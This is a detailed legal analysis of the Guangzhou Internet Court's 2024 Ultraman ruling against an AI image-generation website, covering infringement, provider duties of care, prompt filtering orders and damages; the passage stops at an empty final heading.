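# The Guangzhou Internet Court's Ultraman ruling: duties of care and remedies for generative AI providers

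## The Ultraman dispute and the finding of infringement

On 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court, a specialised court in southern China, held the operator of an AI image service liable for copyright infringement because the service produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. The case is *Shanghai Character License Administrative Co. v. AI Company*, number (2024) Yue 0192 Min Chu No. 113. The operator's website sent users' requests to another company's image model, which the operator had not trained, and showed users the results. The court ordered the operator to prevent further infringing Ultraman pictures and to pay RMB 10,000 (about US$1,400), but refused to make it delete any training data.

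The case concerns who is liable for an image when one company trains the model, another offers it on a website and a user types the request. Courts had little precedent to follow in early 2024. Global Times' *China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement* (2024) and Jiang and Wu's *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence* (2024) both present the judgment as a world first. The catalogue entry for the English translation of the Guangzhou Internet Court judgment more cautiously calls it "possibly the first case ever" to hold the operator of such a website directly liable. Linklaters' *China* (2024) describes it only as a first for China. The judgment has taken legal effect, according to Kangxin's *Guangzhou Court Makes Landmark Decision On AIGC Copyright Infringement* (2024).

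### The court and the law around it

China's three internet courts, in Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou, hear disputes over online copyright infringement. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024) says they usually reach judgment in a few months, compared with six months to two years for ordinary civil litigation. The Guangzhou court issued the Ultraman judgment one month and three days after filing. Its research group, in *2023年广州互联网法院版权典型案例及评析* (2024), counted 10,171 new copyright cases in 2023, 92.33% of them about the right to disseminate works online. A long judgment on a new technology is unusual for a court with that caseload, and the pace may explain some of the gaps in the Ultraman judgment.

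The judgment binds only the parties. Ran, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *China GenAI Litigation Update* that China is not a case-law country, so earlier judgments inform later courts, but those courts remain free to reason differently. The Hangzhou Internet Court reasoned differently within the year, in an Ultraman case against another company.

Much of the difference between those two cases lies in the distinction between direct and contributory copyright infringement. Direct infringement means doing something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying a picture, without permission. Contributory infringement means culpably helping or allowing someone else to do so. When a user makes an infringing picture on a website, the operator infringes directly if it legally counts as the copier. If the user counts as the copier, the operator is liable only for its own part in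 the user's infringement, and the claimant must show that the operator was at fault. Song and Wang describe the Hangzhou ruling as a finding of contributory infringement, because the provider knew or should have known of its users' direct infringement and failed to take effective action.

Ran and colleagues observe that the Guangzhou court found direct infringement without asking what the defendant knew, intended or could control, and considered fault only when deciding damages. They read this as a possible standard of strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

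### The parties and their arguments

The Japanese company Tsuburaya Productions owns the copyright in Ultraman. The franchise began with a television series in 1966, and in 2013 Guinness World Records certified it as the television programme with the most spin-off series, as Wolters Kluwer's *"Awaken, the warrior of light" What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* recounts. Tsuburaya had registered its Ultraman pictures with the Chinese copyright office and given Shanghai Character License Administrative Co. (SCLA) an exclusive licence for China, including the right to sue. Some accounts refer to SCLA as Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co.

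The defendant ran a website given the pseudonym Tab in the published judgment. Ran and colleagues identify the defendant as Guangzhou Nianguang Network Tech. Co. Tab offered a chatbot and an image generator and sold memberships. The image generator sent requests to an unnamed developer's model through a programming interface and received the results. SCLA did not sue the developer.

In late December 2023, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, SCLA found that prompts mentioning Ultraman made Tab produce pictures identical or very close to its own. It went to court alleging that the defendant had used its works without permission to train a model, had generated substantially similar pictures and had profited by selling memberships. Its demands, which HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies* sets out in full, were these:

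- The defendant should stop generating infringing Ultraman pictures at once, take reasonable measures to prevent new ones and remove the Ultraman material from its training dataset.
- It should pay RMB 300,000 in damages and reasonable costs.
- It should bear the court fees.

*生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察* (呉, 2025), which is in Japanese, gives the fullest account of the defence. The defendant said that it had already stopped the alleged infringement when it received the complaint, and that it had not trained any model because the image function ran on a third party's. It argued that SCLA had no direct evidence that it profited from showing or promoting Ultraman. It said that users got a number of free pictures, that membership only lifted the limit, and that it had not collected any of the membership payments at issue. It added that SCLA had not proved a loss of RMB 300,000.

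Kangxin reports that the defendant also argued that the pictures depended on customers' prompts, which it could not control. 呉 does not list this argument. If the defendant did make it, it was probably the defendant's best point on direct infringement, because it raises the possibility that the user did the copying.

The court rejected the demand for deletion because it accepted the defendant's argument that a third party had trained the model. That argument was no defence to the charge of infringement.

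### Access and similarity

Copyright does not stop two people from independently drawing the same thing. Chinese courts therefore find copying only if the defendant had access to the earlier work and the later work is substantially similar to it. A claimant can prove access directly, for instance by showing that the defendant bought the work or once worked for its owner. More often the proof is indirect, and it is enough to show that the work was published before the alleged copy appeared.

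The Guangzhou court presumed that the defendant could have had access to the Ultraman works. The series is famous in China, anyone can watch and download it on major video platforms such as iQIYI, and the defendant offered no evidence to the contrary.

The court assessed similarity against a drawing of Ultraman Tiga, one of the franchise's heroes, in what the judgment calls his composite form. 呉 lists seven features of the design. The body is silver, with red, blue and yellow lines all over it. A central line runs from a crystal on the forehead down to the mouth, with an egg-shaped eye on either side. Alternating silver and yellow stripes, joined by blue ones, form a V-shaped breastplate from the shoulders across the chest. The other features are a winged V of silver lines on the upper abdomen, red lines in the shape of an H from the armpits down to the knees, blue lines along the flanks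 and thighs, and silver diamonds over the knees.

The court then sorted ten generated pictures by how much of this design they retained. The dispute involved the reproduction right, which covers making one or more copies of a work by printing, photographing, digitising or similar means, and the adaptation right, which covers changing a work to create a new, original one.

| Generated pictures | What the court saw | Right infringed |
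|---|---|---|
| Figures 1 to 3 | Silver body with coloured stripes, central line and egg-shaped eyes, V-shaped breastplate, crystal on the chest with an indicator lamp | Reproduction |
| Figures 4 to 6 | The breastplate, chest crystal and red H-shaped lines, drawn as an illustration and visibly different from the original | Adaptation |
| Figures 7 to 10 | Typical elements of Ultraman combined with other companies' cartoon characters | Adaptation |

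Figures 1 to 3 lacked some of the seven features, but the court found several important ones, judged the likeness extremely high and held that the defendant had copied the character's original expression. Figures 4 to 10 kept part of that expression and added something new, which made them unauthorised adaptations.

Three simple prompts in the evidence produced such pictures. When a user asked Tab to generate Ultraman, it returned a picture matching the character. When the user asked for Ultraman joined with long hair, it returned the same figure with long hair. A request for Ultraman in an illustration style produced an illustrated version that kept his features. These prompts fit the numbered figures only loosely. The illustration prompt matches the description of figures 4 to 6, and the long-haired Ultraman resembles figures 7 to 10 because it adds something foreign to the character, but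 King & Wood Mallesons describe all three prompts under the reproduction right.

Bird & Bird note that some defendants in American lawsuits accuse claimants of "hacking" the systems with prompts carefully built to force out a copy. That accusation would have been hard to make here. SCLA typed a name without describing a silver body or a V-shaped breastplate, so those details can only have come from the model.

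呉 argues, more radically, that courts should compare prompts instead of pictures. On this view, a user who borrows the original work's own terms may infringe, while one who reaches a similar picture through different words does not. Both methods lead to the same result in the Ultraman case, because the prompts consisted of little more than the character's name. But the proposal looks wrong as a general rule, because a service that returned an exact Ultraman to someone who asked for "a silver giant from space" would escape liability, although the owner's loss would be the same. The Guangzhou court compared the pictures, as courts already do with drawings made by people.

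Jiang and Wu raise a different objection, that the court should have addressed whether the generated pictures can themselves be protected by copyright. The objection is strongest for adaptation, because Chinese law defines an adaptation as a new work with its own originality. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court had recognised copyright in an AI-generated image, but there the user had repeatedly refined his prompts, adjusted settings and selected among the results. Someone who types "Ultraman in illustration style" has done almost none of this. If nobody contributed any originality to figures 4 to 10, they may not be adaptations in the strict sense, and the court might have done better to treat them as partial copies, though the defendant would still have infringed.

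### The right the court left alone

SCLA also invoked the right of dissemination through information networks, which covers putting a work online so that the public can access it when and where they choose. The court did not rule on this claim. It had already found that the same conduct infringed the reproduction and adaptation rights, and given how new the situation was, it saw no need to examine that conduct again under another right.

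Published summaries differ on which rights the court found infringed. Ran and colleagues, who write for the law firm Covington & Burling, name reproduction and online communication but not adaptation, although they also say the court found that the pictures "copied or adapted" the character. Wolters Kluwer lists all three rights, and LexBlog also reports that the court found an infringement of the dissemination right.

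The better evidence indicates that the court did not decide whether the dissemination right was infringed. 呉, who follows the judgment heading by heading, reports findings on reproduction and adaptation but none on dissemination. King & Wood Mallesons, who cite the judgment by page, say the same, as does Beijing East IP's *An AI Company Generated Ultraman Pictures Were Found Liable Of Copyright Infringement* (2024). Rouse's *The Guangzhou Internet Court Concludes First Instance Hearing* (2024), which draws on the court's notice, lists reproduction and adaptation as the rights infringed. Wolters Kluwer says that the court relied on its analysis of those two rights in addressing dissemination. This is nearly right, but the court used that analysis as a reason not to decide the dissemination claim.

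The court passed over the right of dissemination, which it handles every day and which arguably best describes what a website operator does. This left the whole finding dependent on the claim that this defendant had copied and adapted the work.

### Whose access?

The presumption of access is the weakest part of the reasoning. It makes sense for a human artist, because someone who could have seen a drawing and then produces one very like it has probably copied it. But Tab's operator used another company's model to generate the pictures. Even if the operator's staff had watched every episode of Ultraman on iQIYI, that would not explain why the model could draw the character. The model could do so because it was exposed to Ultraman images in training, which the developer presumably arranged.

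LexBlog says the court found a good chance that the AI system had been exposed to an Ultraman image online. That description fits the technology better, but 呉, HFG and Beijing East IP all report that the court presumed access by the defendant. 呉 asks whose access should count, the defendant's or the outside developer's, and leaves the question open. He adds that a work's mere presence on the internet cannot prove access when an AI system made the picture.

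That last doubt goes too far on these facts. A model that generates the right crystal, eyes and breastplate when given only Ultraman's name was almost certainly trained on pictures of him, and coincidence is not a serious alternative. Somebody in the chain copied, but it is uncertain who.

丁 argued earlier, in *接触要件的基本内涵及认定规则*, that Chinese copyright law requires the defendant to have used the earlier work in making its own, and that possible access is only indirect evidence of this. The claimant has to prove possible access and a telling similarity, and the defendant then has to prove independent creation. SCLA easily met its burden under that scheme. The defendant would have had to show how somebody else's model learned to draw Ultraman, probably from records it had never seen. Jiang and Wu say that the court shifted the burden of proving causation to the defendant and so avoided evidentiary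 difficulties that European and American courts face. This spares claimants from having to find evidence in training data they cannot inspect. It is harsher on a company that only rents access to a model, though such a company can ask its supplier for information or for a promise to cover its losses.

The court could have reached the same result on sounder grounds by holding that a company which offers image generation as its own service, on its own site, makes the copies that the service delivers. Each picture Tab generated in response to a prompt was a new copy, whatever had happened in training. Japanese law allows for this kind of attribution, and 呉 cites a government committee's view that someone other than the person who physically makes a copy can, in certain circumstances, count as the infringer. LexBlog would probably disagree with this approach, since it doubts that a company directly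 copies anything by merely giving the public access to a model. It also faults the court for not discussing how developer and operator should share liability.

The Guangzhou court answered the objection about the third party's model by citing China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Under the measures, a company is a provider even if it accesses the model through a programming interface.

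## Who counts as a provider, and the three duties of care

The Interim Measures had been in force for about four months when SCLA found the pictures on Tab. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued them on 10 July 2023 with six other bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies and research institutes that use the technology without offering it to the public.

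The April 2023 draft required every provider to apply for a security assessment before opening to the public. The final version is milder and requires one only from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023).

### What an agency's rule can do in a copyright case

The Interim Measures are a departmental rule, which ranks below the statutes of the National People's Congress and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Article 21 allows agencies to punish a provider under existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws don't cover a violation, agencies can warn the provider, criticise it publicly, order it to correct the violation and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The article does not create a right to compensation, so a copyright owner cannot win damages simply by showing that a provider broke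 the measures.

SCLA sued under the Copyright Law, and 呉 reports that the court based the defendant's liability to stop infringing and pay damages on its Articles 52 and 53. The court used the Interim Measures to decide who is responsible for an AI service and how much care that company owes. Under Supreme People's Court rules of 2009, a civil court may use a document of the Measures' rank in its reasoning if it finds the document lawful and valid. Common-law judges do something similar when they treat breach of a safety regulation as evidence of negligence.

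The measures are a fair guide to what a copyright owner can expect, even if the agencies wrote them mainly to keep public order. Much of Article 4 concerns subversion, terrorism, obscenity and false information, and breaking a public-order rule is not obviously carelessness towards the licensee of a television character. But Article 1 includes protecting citizens' and organisations' lawful rights among the measures' aims, and Article 4(3) requires providers to respect intellectual property.

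### The company that rented its model

According to King & Wood Mallesons, the defendant argued that the Interim Measures did not apply to it because it relied on another company's model. The court responded by citing the definition of providers in Article 22(2). The unofficial translation archived as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) defines them as "organizations and individuals that use generative AI technology to provide generative AI services", including "through programmable interfaces and other means". Tab's operator was a provider because it offered the public an image generator that ran on generative AI, regardless of who had trained the model.

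The parenthesis fits Tab less well than most summaries of the case suggest. The official Chinese text refers to offering a service *by providing* a programmable interface (通过提供可编程接口), which describes a company that opens its model to others. Tab used the interface, so the parenthesis describes the developer, while Tab still counts as a provider under the main clause. On this reading, one picture can have two providers, and the article contains no rule for dividing responsibility between them.

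The older Deep Synthesis Provisions, which three agencies issued in November 2022 to govern AI-generated and AI-altered media, draw a finer distinction between the company that offers a service and the "technical supporter" that supplies the technology behind it. In those terms, Tab's operator was the provider and the developer was probably the technical supporter.

The regulator now has a separate procedure for companies in Tab's position. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), local offices register applications that call an already filed model through a programming interface, while other services file with the national office. By 31 October 2026 there were 955 registered applications and 1,245 filed services. Both procedures rest on the Interim Measures, so the court's view that the measures cover a company without its own model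 matches the regulator's routine practice.

A company can be a provider under the regulator's definition, and owe duties to the regulator, without itself doing the acts that copyright reserves to the owner. 呉 presents that definition, in Article 22(2), as the court's reason for treating the defendant as the infringer, but the definition alone does not establish who copied Ultraman.

In *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (2025), the law professor Xiong Qi attributes the difficulty to the regulations, which he argues fail to separate providing content from providing a service. For example, Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes providers responsible as "producers of online information content", while Article 15 requires them to handle complaints as a platform would. Xiong would keep classifying AI platforms as network service providers and apply to them, by analogy, the rules for companies that store users'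 files. Under those rules, liability depends largely on what the company knew and whether it acted. If the Guangzhou court had taken this approach, Tab's precautions would have been relevant to whether it was liable at all.

### A way to complain

Article 15 requires providers to set up "easy complaint and reporting portals". They must also publish how they handle complaints and how long this takes, deal with complaints promptly and report the outcome. Tab's website still had no complaint mechanism by the date of the trial. This mattered to the court because, as HFG reports, SCLA had difficulty complaining about the pictures without one.

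This looks like the least excusable of Tab's failures. The Deep Synthesis Provisions had required a similar channel since January 2023, and a web form costs very little. By the time of the trial, the operator had started filtering prompts in response to the lawsuit, but it still had not given copyright owners anywhere to send complaints.

### A warning to users

The court based the duty to warn on two clauses of Article 4. Clause 3 requires those who provide or use generative AI to "respect intellectual property rights", and clause 5 requires them to "employ effective measures to increase transparency". Under this duty, providers must remind users, in the service agreement or by other means, not to infringe other people's copyright. The court thought the reminder necessary because users may not clearly understand that the output can infringe someone's rights. Wolters Kluwer notes that Tab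 had no relevant user agreement or terms of service.

The reason is sensible, but neither clause mentions a warning. Either Article 9 or Article 10 would have supported the same finding with less interpretation. Article 9 requires providers to sign agreements with registered users that set out both sides' rights and obligations, and Article 10 requires providers to guide users towards lawful use of the technology.

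### A label on the picture

Article 12 requires providers to "label generated content such as images and video" in accordance with the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Article 16 of those provisions requires a provider to mark all generated content in a way that does not interfere with its use. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label, in a reasonable place, where the service "may cause confusion or misidentification" among the public (可能导致公众混淆或者误认).

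The court relied on Article 17, which covers chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person, synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, lifelike immersive scenes, and any other service that generates or significantly changes content. A generator of superhero pictures fits most naturally in the last category.

Tab did not conspicuously label its pictures as AI-generated. The court held that such labels serve the public's right to know and protect rights holders, who can then recognise AI-generated pictures and choose a more targeted way to enforce their rights.

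It is less clear what confusion the court feared. Most of the examples in Article 17 concern synthetic material that people might take for real, and nobody would mistake a picture of Ultraman for a real photograph. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the public might mistake Tab's pictures for the rights holder's own. That fits the court's concern for rights holders, but confusion about a picture's source is closer to trade mark law than to deepfakes.

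### Care that a young industry can afford

The court limited these duties. It said that generative AI was still at an early stage, that overburdening providers would be unwise, and that they should actively take "reasonable and affordable" precautions. Article 3 of the Interim Measures similarly provides for "tolerant and cautious" regulation.

Zhou Chengxiong, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Global Times that the judgment might make some Chinese AI companies hesitate to invest because they would see the legal risk as too high. His worry makes more sense as a response to the finding of infringement than to the three duties. A small company could meet the duties within days by adding a form, a paragraph of terms and a label, but these steps would not have prevented the finding of infringement.

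The ceiling may also explain why the court did not count the lack of a check on generated results among Tab's failures. Article 10 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers to review users' inputs and the generated results, by technical means or by hand, and to keep a library of features for recognising illegal content. Checking results could have caught an Ultraman image before the user saw it. A small website could not screen every picture against every protected character, but it could screen for a few dozen famous ones, and the court could have required that much without abandoning its own standard.

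### Where fault enters

The court did not rely on the three failures to find infringement. It first established access and similarity and found that the defendant had infringed two of SCLA's rights. It then ordered the defendant to stop, citing Article 14 of the Interim Measures, which requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the problem through measures such as further training the model, and report to the authorities. Beijing East IP's account of this part of the judgment contains no discussion of fault.

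The court considered fault only when deciding whether to order compensation. It reasoned that this was necessary because generative AI is a tool that people can use lawfully or unlawfully. The defendant had met none of the three duties, so the court found it subjectively at fault and liable for compensation.

This order of reasoning follows a familiar division in Chinese civil law, where an owner can usually have an infringement stopped without proving fault but can get damages only if the infringer was at fault. The general fault rule is Article 1165 of the Civil Code. 刘 and 马 point out that existing AI regulations mainly supervise providers, so courts must still judge a user's liability for harmful synthetic content under that article. For providers, the Guangzhou court could use the regulations to determine what counts as fault.

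The court did not face a provider that met all three duties and still produced Ultraman, so how it would rule is an inference. Suppose an image service has a complaints form, clear terms and a label on every picture, and its model draws Ultraman on request. The court would still presume access and the pictures would be just as similar, so the provider would have infringed and would be ordered to stop. But the claimant could not point to any of the three failures, so its claim for damages should fail unless it proved some other fault. Bird & Bird read the judgment in much the same way, describing such governance measures as limiting a provider's exposure to damages.

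The protection would last only until the claimant used the complaints form, because the provider would then know about the pictures and Article 14 would require it to act. Failing to act at that point would be a clearer fault than omitting a label.

Outside copyright, a provider's liability can depend entirely on whether it took reasonable care. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court found a chatbot provider not liable for a false answer because the provider had taken reasonable care, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026).

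### Would these duties have prevented the pictures?

A label would not have prevented any of the pictures, because the provider adds it after a picture is generated. A warning might deter some users who want to sell what they generate, but it would not have stopped SCLA, which entered the prompts to test Tab. A complaints form could have helped only with later pictures. The operator began filtering prompts when it received the court papers, so it might have done the same after a complaint, and SCLA might then have had less reason to sue.

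Xiong Qi's proposals come closer to prevention. If particular prompts reliably reproduce infringing content, the measures a platform may have to take would include changing the model's parameters. Tab's model fits this description, since it produced Ultraman when a user typed little more than the character's name, but a company that rents its model would have to ask the developer to make the change. Xiong would also require a platform that receives a valid notice to label the part of its output that involves someone else's work. Viewers would then learn whose character it was, which they can't learn from an "AI-generated" label.

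If meeting the duties would not have stopped the pictures, it is odd that breaching them should lead to damages, because negligence normally requires that the carelessness caused the loss. Jiang and Wu credit the court's focus on the duty of care with shifting the burden of proving causation to the defendant. This helps claimants in practice, because a copyright owner can see whether a website has a complaints form, terms of service and labels just by visiting it.

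However, the court may not really have shifted the burden of proof on causation. If the defendant had been free to disprove causation, it could have argued that a label is added too late to affect what the model draws. The court seems instead to have treated the three failures as showing that the defendant deserved to pay, without asking what each had caused. That is workable when the sum is small. For larger claims it would give providers an odd incentive, because an otherwise careful company would have to pay for lacking a complaints form, while a company that met all the formal requirements might avoid paying even if its model could reproduce many of other people's characters.

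### The duties since September 2025

The labelling duty has changed most. The court had only a general duty to apply, but providers have had detailed instructions since 1 September 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) came into force. CADE's *China enforces new AI content identification rules starting today* describes the two kinds of label. Users can see or hear explicit labels, such as watermarks, while implicit labels are technical markers inside the file. A mandatory national standard fixes the format of both, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025).

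Under the new rules, Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions still determines which services need a visible label, so it still matters whether their content could cause confusion. When a provider lets users download, copy or export such content, the file must carry the visible label too. This would have mattered on Tab, where users could download the pictures. Article 5 of the new rules makes the older duty under Article 16 of the Provisions more specific by requiring an implicit label in the file's metadata, with information about the nature of the content, the provider's name or code and a reference number. Users who publish generated content online must declare it and use the platform's labelling function.

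These changes make the court's second reason for labelling more convincing than it was in 2024. A visible "AI" in the corner of a picture shows that a machine made it, but not which website a copyright owner should pursue. If the metadata includes the provider's name or code, a copyright owner who finds an Ultraman image on a shopping site can trace it to the service that produced it. This method can easily fail, because a screenshot does not preserve the metadata, and some people will remove or hide labels even though Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions forbids it.

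In November 2026 the regulator still cited the Interim Measures as the basis for its latest round of filings, so the complaint duty in Article 15 and the general clauses behind the duty to warn remain available to courts. Providers also now have a disclosure duty that Tab's users never benefited from. A live service must display, prominently or on its product page, the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number. Qianlong's *北京市新增1款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) includes the Beijing authorities' version of this requirement and a reminder to label output under the 2025 rules. A claimant in SCLA's position could now expect to learn from the website whose model generated the pictures, and could then decide whether to sue the developer as well.

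## The remedies: blocking, damages and the refusal to order deletion of training data

SCLA had sued only the company that ran the website, and this limited what the court could usefully order.

### The order to stop the pictures

As soon as it received the court papers, the defendant took the disputed pictures off its website and blocked prompts containing the word "Ultraman". Wolters Kluwer reports that users could still generate the character with related terms such as "Tiga". SCLA demonstrated this at trial, which weakened the defendant's claim that it had already stopped the infringement.

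The court acknowledged that the filter had some effect but required the defendant to go further. In HFG's translation, the judgment orders the defendant to stop infringing and, while providing its services, to "take corresponding technical measures to prevent users from generating images that infringe" SCLA's copyright. The order does not specify a method or a degree of success, but the court addressed both in its reasoning. It named keyword filtering as one suitable measure, in a passage that Xiong quotes, and described the result it expected when people use Ultraman-related prompts normally.

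Law firms' translations of that last passage would place quite different demands on the defendant. HFG takes it to mean that users must remain able to enter such prompts normally, without getting a picture substantially similar to SCLA's works. On that reading, a website that refused every request for Ultraman would not comply. In Beijing East IP's version, normal use of such prompts must no longer produce a substantially similar picture, so a website that refused the requests would comply. King & Wood Mallesons leave out the word "normal" and say that no Ultraman-related prompt may produce such a picture.

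Beijing East IP's reading is the most plausible. HFG also introduces the passage as stating how far the defendant must go, and it would be odd for the court to guarantee that users can enter Ultraman prompts when neither party had asked for that. The court suggested keyword filtering, which works by refusing prompts.

If so, the word "normal" protects the provider. A parent who types "Tiga birthday card" is using the service normally, while someone who keeps trying different text to get past the filter is not. A user who describes a silver giant with a crystal on his chest, without naming him, is harder to classify. The court's reasoning may not cover that prompt, but its order covers any infringing picture.

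### Filtering prompts and checking pictures

A prompt filter compares what the user types with a list of forbidden terms before the website sends the request to the model. It is cheap, and a company can run one without the developer's help, but it recognises only the terms on its list. Tab's operator could quickly have added "Tiga", "Dyna" and the other heroes, along with common misspellings and the names in other languages, but not every possible description of the character. Xiong adds that users can use their own algorithms to reword a blocked prompt.

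Such a filter also blocks harmless requests. A simple keyword filter would block a request for a drawing of a queue outside an Ultraman film, even though the drawing doesn't need to show the character.

An output check examines the finished picture before the user sees it, so the wording of the prompt no longer matters. Deciding what to compare the picture with is difficult. Xiong describes the fingerprinting that video platforms use, in which software breaks an uploaded file into frames, converts them into compact data and looks for a match with a copy supplied by the owner. This works for uploads of existing films, but a generated picture is new each time, and Xiong concludes that providers cannot use the technique to stop repeat infringement.

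He is probably right about fingerprints, but his argument does not rule out every output check. Image-recognition software can learn to identify a character in pictures it has never processed. Such a check would probably catch the close copies in figures 1 to 3 but be less reliable with the mixed characters in figures 7 to 10. It would also withhold some pictures that do not infringe, because the software produces only a score. Someone has to choose the cutoff, and no cutoff corresponds exactly to the legal test of substantial similarity.

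Each method catches some of what the other misses. A longer list of names would have blocked the prompts SCLA used at trial, and an output check could have caught many of the pictures that users got by describing the character.

### Complying without control of the model

Tab's operator could do all of this on its own side of the programming interface. It could also rewrite prompts before forwarding them or suspend users who repeatedly tried to bypass the filter. It could not retrain the model, although Article 14 of the Interim Measures includes further training among its corrective measures. If its own checks kept failing, it could ask the developer for a change, find another supplier or switch off the image generator.

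The order was demanding, but the provider could comply with it because it concerned one franchise with a known set of names and designs. Bird & Bird summarise it as requiring technical measures such as keyword filters.

The main objection to this remedy, which Ghosh (2024) raises in *Ultrainfringing*, is that it is unclear how much filtering a court can require and what triggers the duty to filter. He notes that American courts have faced similar questions about companies like YouTube. The trigger is clear enough for this defendant, because the judgment itself imposes the duty, but the order does not establish whether another provider should filter a famous character before anyone complains.

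It is unclear how much filtering the order requires, even for Tab's operator. If its filters stopped 9,999 infringing Ultraman pictures and missed one, the order, read literally, would forbid that one too. But the court's own standard is "reasonable and affordable" precautions, which would be a strange way to describe a duty never to fail. A judge asked to enforce the order would do best to repeat SCLA's test by entering a range of ordinary prompts and looking at the results.

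Ordering a result and leaving the method to the provider makes sense because judges know less about filters than the people who run them, and a detailed technical order might be out of date within months. But the provider then bears the risk that its method falls short, and the easiest way to reduce that risk is to block too much. Xiong warns that strict advance filtering can harm users' lawful interests and raise costs for smaller companies. He would give users an effective way to contest a copyright notice that leads to a restriction. The Guangzhou order contains no such procedure. Blocking Ultraman prompts on one website is a minor inconvenience, but blocking thousands of characters in the same way would make an image generator much less useful.

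### How the court arrived at RMB 10,000

Article 54 of the Copyright Law bases damages on the owner's actual loss or the infringer's unlawful gains. If both are hard to calculate, the court may use a licence fee as a guide. If that is also hard to determine, the court sets a sum between RMB 500 and RMB 5 million, depending on the circumstances.

According to 呉, the evidence established neither SCLA's loss nor the defendant's unlawful profit. Both would have been hard to prove. For its loss, SCLA would have needed to show that people generated Ultraman pictures instead of buying licensed products, or that it had lost a licensing deal because Tab used the character for free. Many users who typed "Ultraman" out of curiosity would never have bought anything.

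The defendant's profit from the Ultraman images was no easier to isolate. Its website offered a chatbot as well as images, and members could ask for pictures of anything, so even complete accounts would not have shown how much of a membership fee was attributable to Ultraman.

The court therefore fixed the sum at its discretion, and Beijing East IP list what it considered:

- the high market popularity of the Ultraman works
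- the defendant's technical measures after SCLA sued, which had some effect
- the limited scope of the infringement
- the reasonable cost to SCLA of protecting its rights

Ultraman's fame and SCLA's costs supported a higher award, while the filtering and the limited scope supported a lower one. The court does not appear to have assigned a figure to any of these factors. It awarded RMB 10,000, including expenses. This is one thirtieth of the claim, twenty times the statutory minimum and 0.2% of the maximum.

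Wolters Kluwer says the scope was limited because only paying members could obtain the pictures. This is doubtful, because 呉 records the defendant's statement that users got a number of pictures free. The short period in dispute may be a better explanation. SCLA sued within weeks of finding the pictures, although they may have been available for some time before.

Reducing damages because of the filter makes sense, since a provider that acts quickly causes less harm. But the reduction was generous, because the defendant added the filter only after SCLA sued, and it failed when users typed "Tiga".

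The court split the RMB 2,900 in court fees, charging SCLA RMB 1,400 and the defendant RMB 1,500. After paying its share, SCLA had RMB 8,600 of its damages left to cover lawyers, evidence and whatever harm the pictures had done, so it very likely lost money on the case.

### Is the sum too small?

Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, argues for modest awards. He writes mainly about rights such as reputation and likeness, but he cites the Guangzhou ruling, and much of his reasoning carries over to copyright. He reasons that a provider whose system generates infringing content normally causes harm through negligence, not intent, and that the content often has limited reach because it appears in an exchange with one user. He would also exclude harm that follows when someone uses the content elsewhere. On this view, if a seller printed a generated Ultraman picture on T-shirts, the seller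 should be liable for the T-shirts and Tab's operator only for generating the picture.

This fairly describes the harm SCLA proved. To justify an award of RMB 300,000, SCLA would have needed some evidence of lost business or substantial profit, and it had none. Like the Guangzhou court, the Hangzhou court awarded a small part of the claim in its own Ultraman case, granting RMB 30,000 of the RMB 300,000 claimed, according to Hogan Lovells.

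But RMB 10,000 in damages is a weak deterrent. A model that can draw Ultraman can probably draw hundreds of other characters, and few of their owners will sue when they expect to recover less than they spend. If one owner in ten sued and won the same amount, a provider would expect to pay RMB 1,000 per character. That could easily be less than a licence would cost, so a provider might sensibly wait to be sued.

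Wolters Kluwer links the reduced award to the court's wish not to overburden a young industry, but industrial policy is not among the factors the court reportedly used to set the sum. Bird & Bird expects the low figure to offer providers some reassurance. That reassurance should be limited, because most of the pressure on Tab's operator came from the blocking order. Such an order can cost a company much more than the damages if it forces the company to build an output check or give up a popular service.

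SCLA might have obtained more with better evidence. For example, it could have produced comparable licences to show what a website would normally pay to offer Ultraman pictures. Under Article 54, a court can also order an infringer to hand over its accounts once the claimant has done what it reasonably can to prove its case. The accounts would have given the court a starting figure, though they would not have separated Ultraman from everything else on Tab.

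### The training data

The court refused to order the removal of Ultraman material from the training dataset solely because the defendant had not trained the model.

呉 and the law firms all report the court's finding that the defendant did no training. But in describing how Tab worked, 呉 also writes that the defendant connected to the developer's system and had the AI learn, producing a particular generative AI for the public. This is probably loose wording, but if it means that the defendant adapted the model with its own data, the defendant might have had something to delete.

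Given that finding, the court was right to refuse, because an order to delete files that the defendant did not hold would have achieved nothing. The refusal establishes only that a provider that has not trained a model need not delete training data. The court did not hold that the developer had used the Ultraman pictures lawfully, and as Bird & Bird point out, it could not rule on the developer's liability because the developer was not a party.

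Whether training infringes copyright is a separate question, which the Supreme People's Court took up in September 2026. *AI 纠纷解决（二）* (Ye, Zhao and Lu, 2026), published in April 2026 by lawyers at Han Kun, argues that unlicensed training may well infringe the reproduction right, because developers load, analyse and store the works on their servers. These copies exist before anyone types a prompt, so on this view a developer could infringe even if its model never produced a recognisable Ultraman.

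### What deletion would involve

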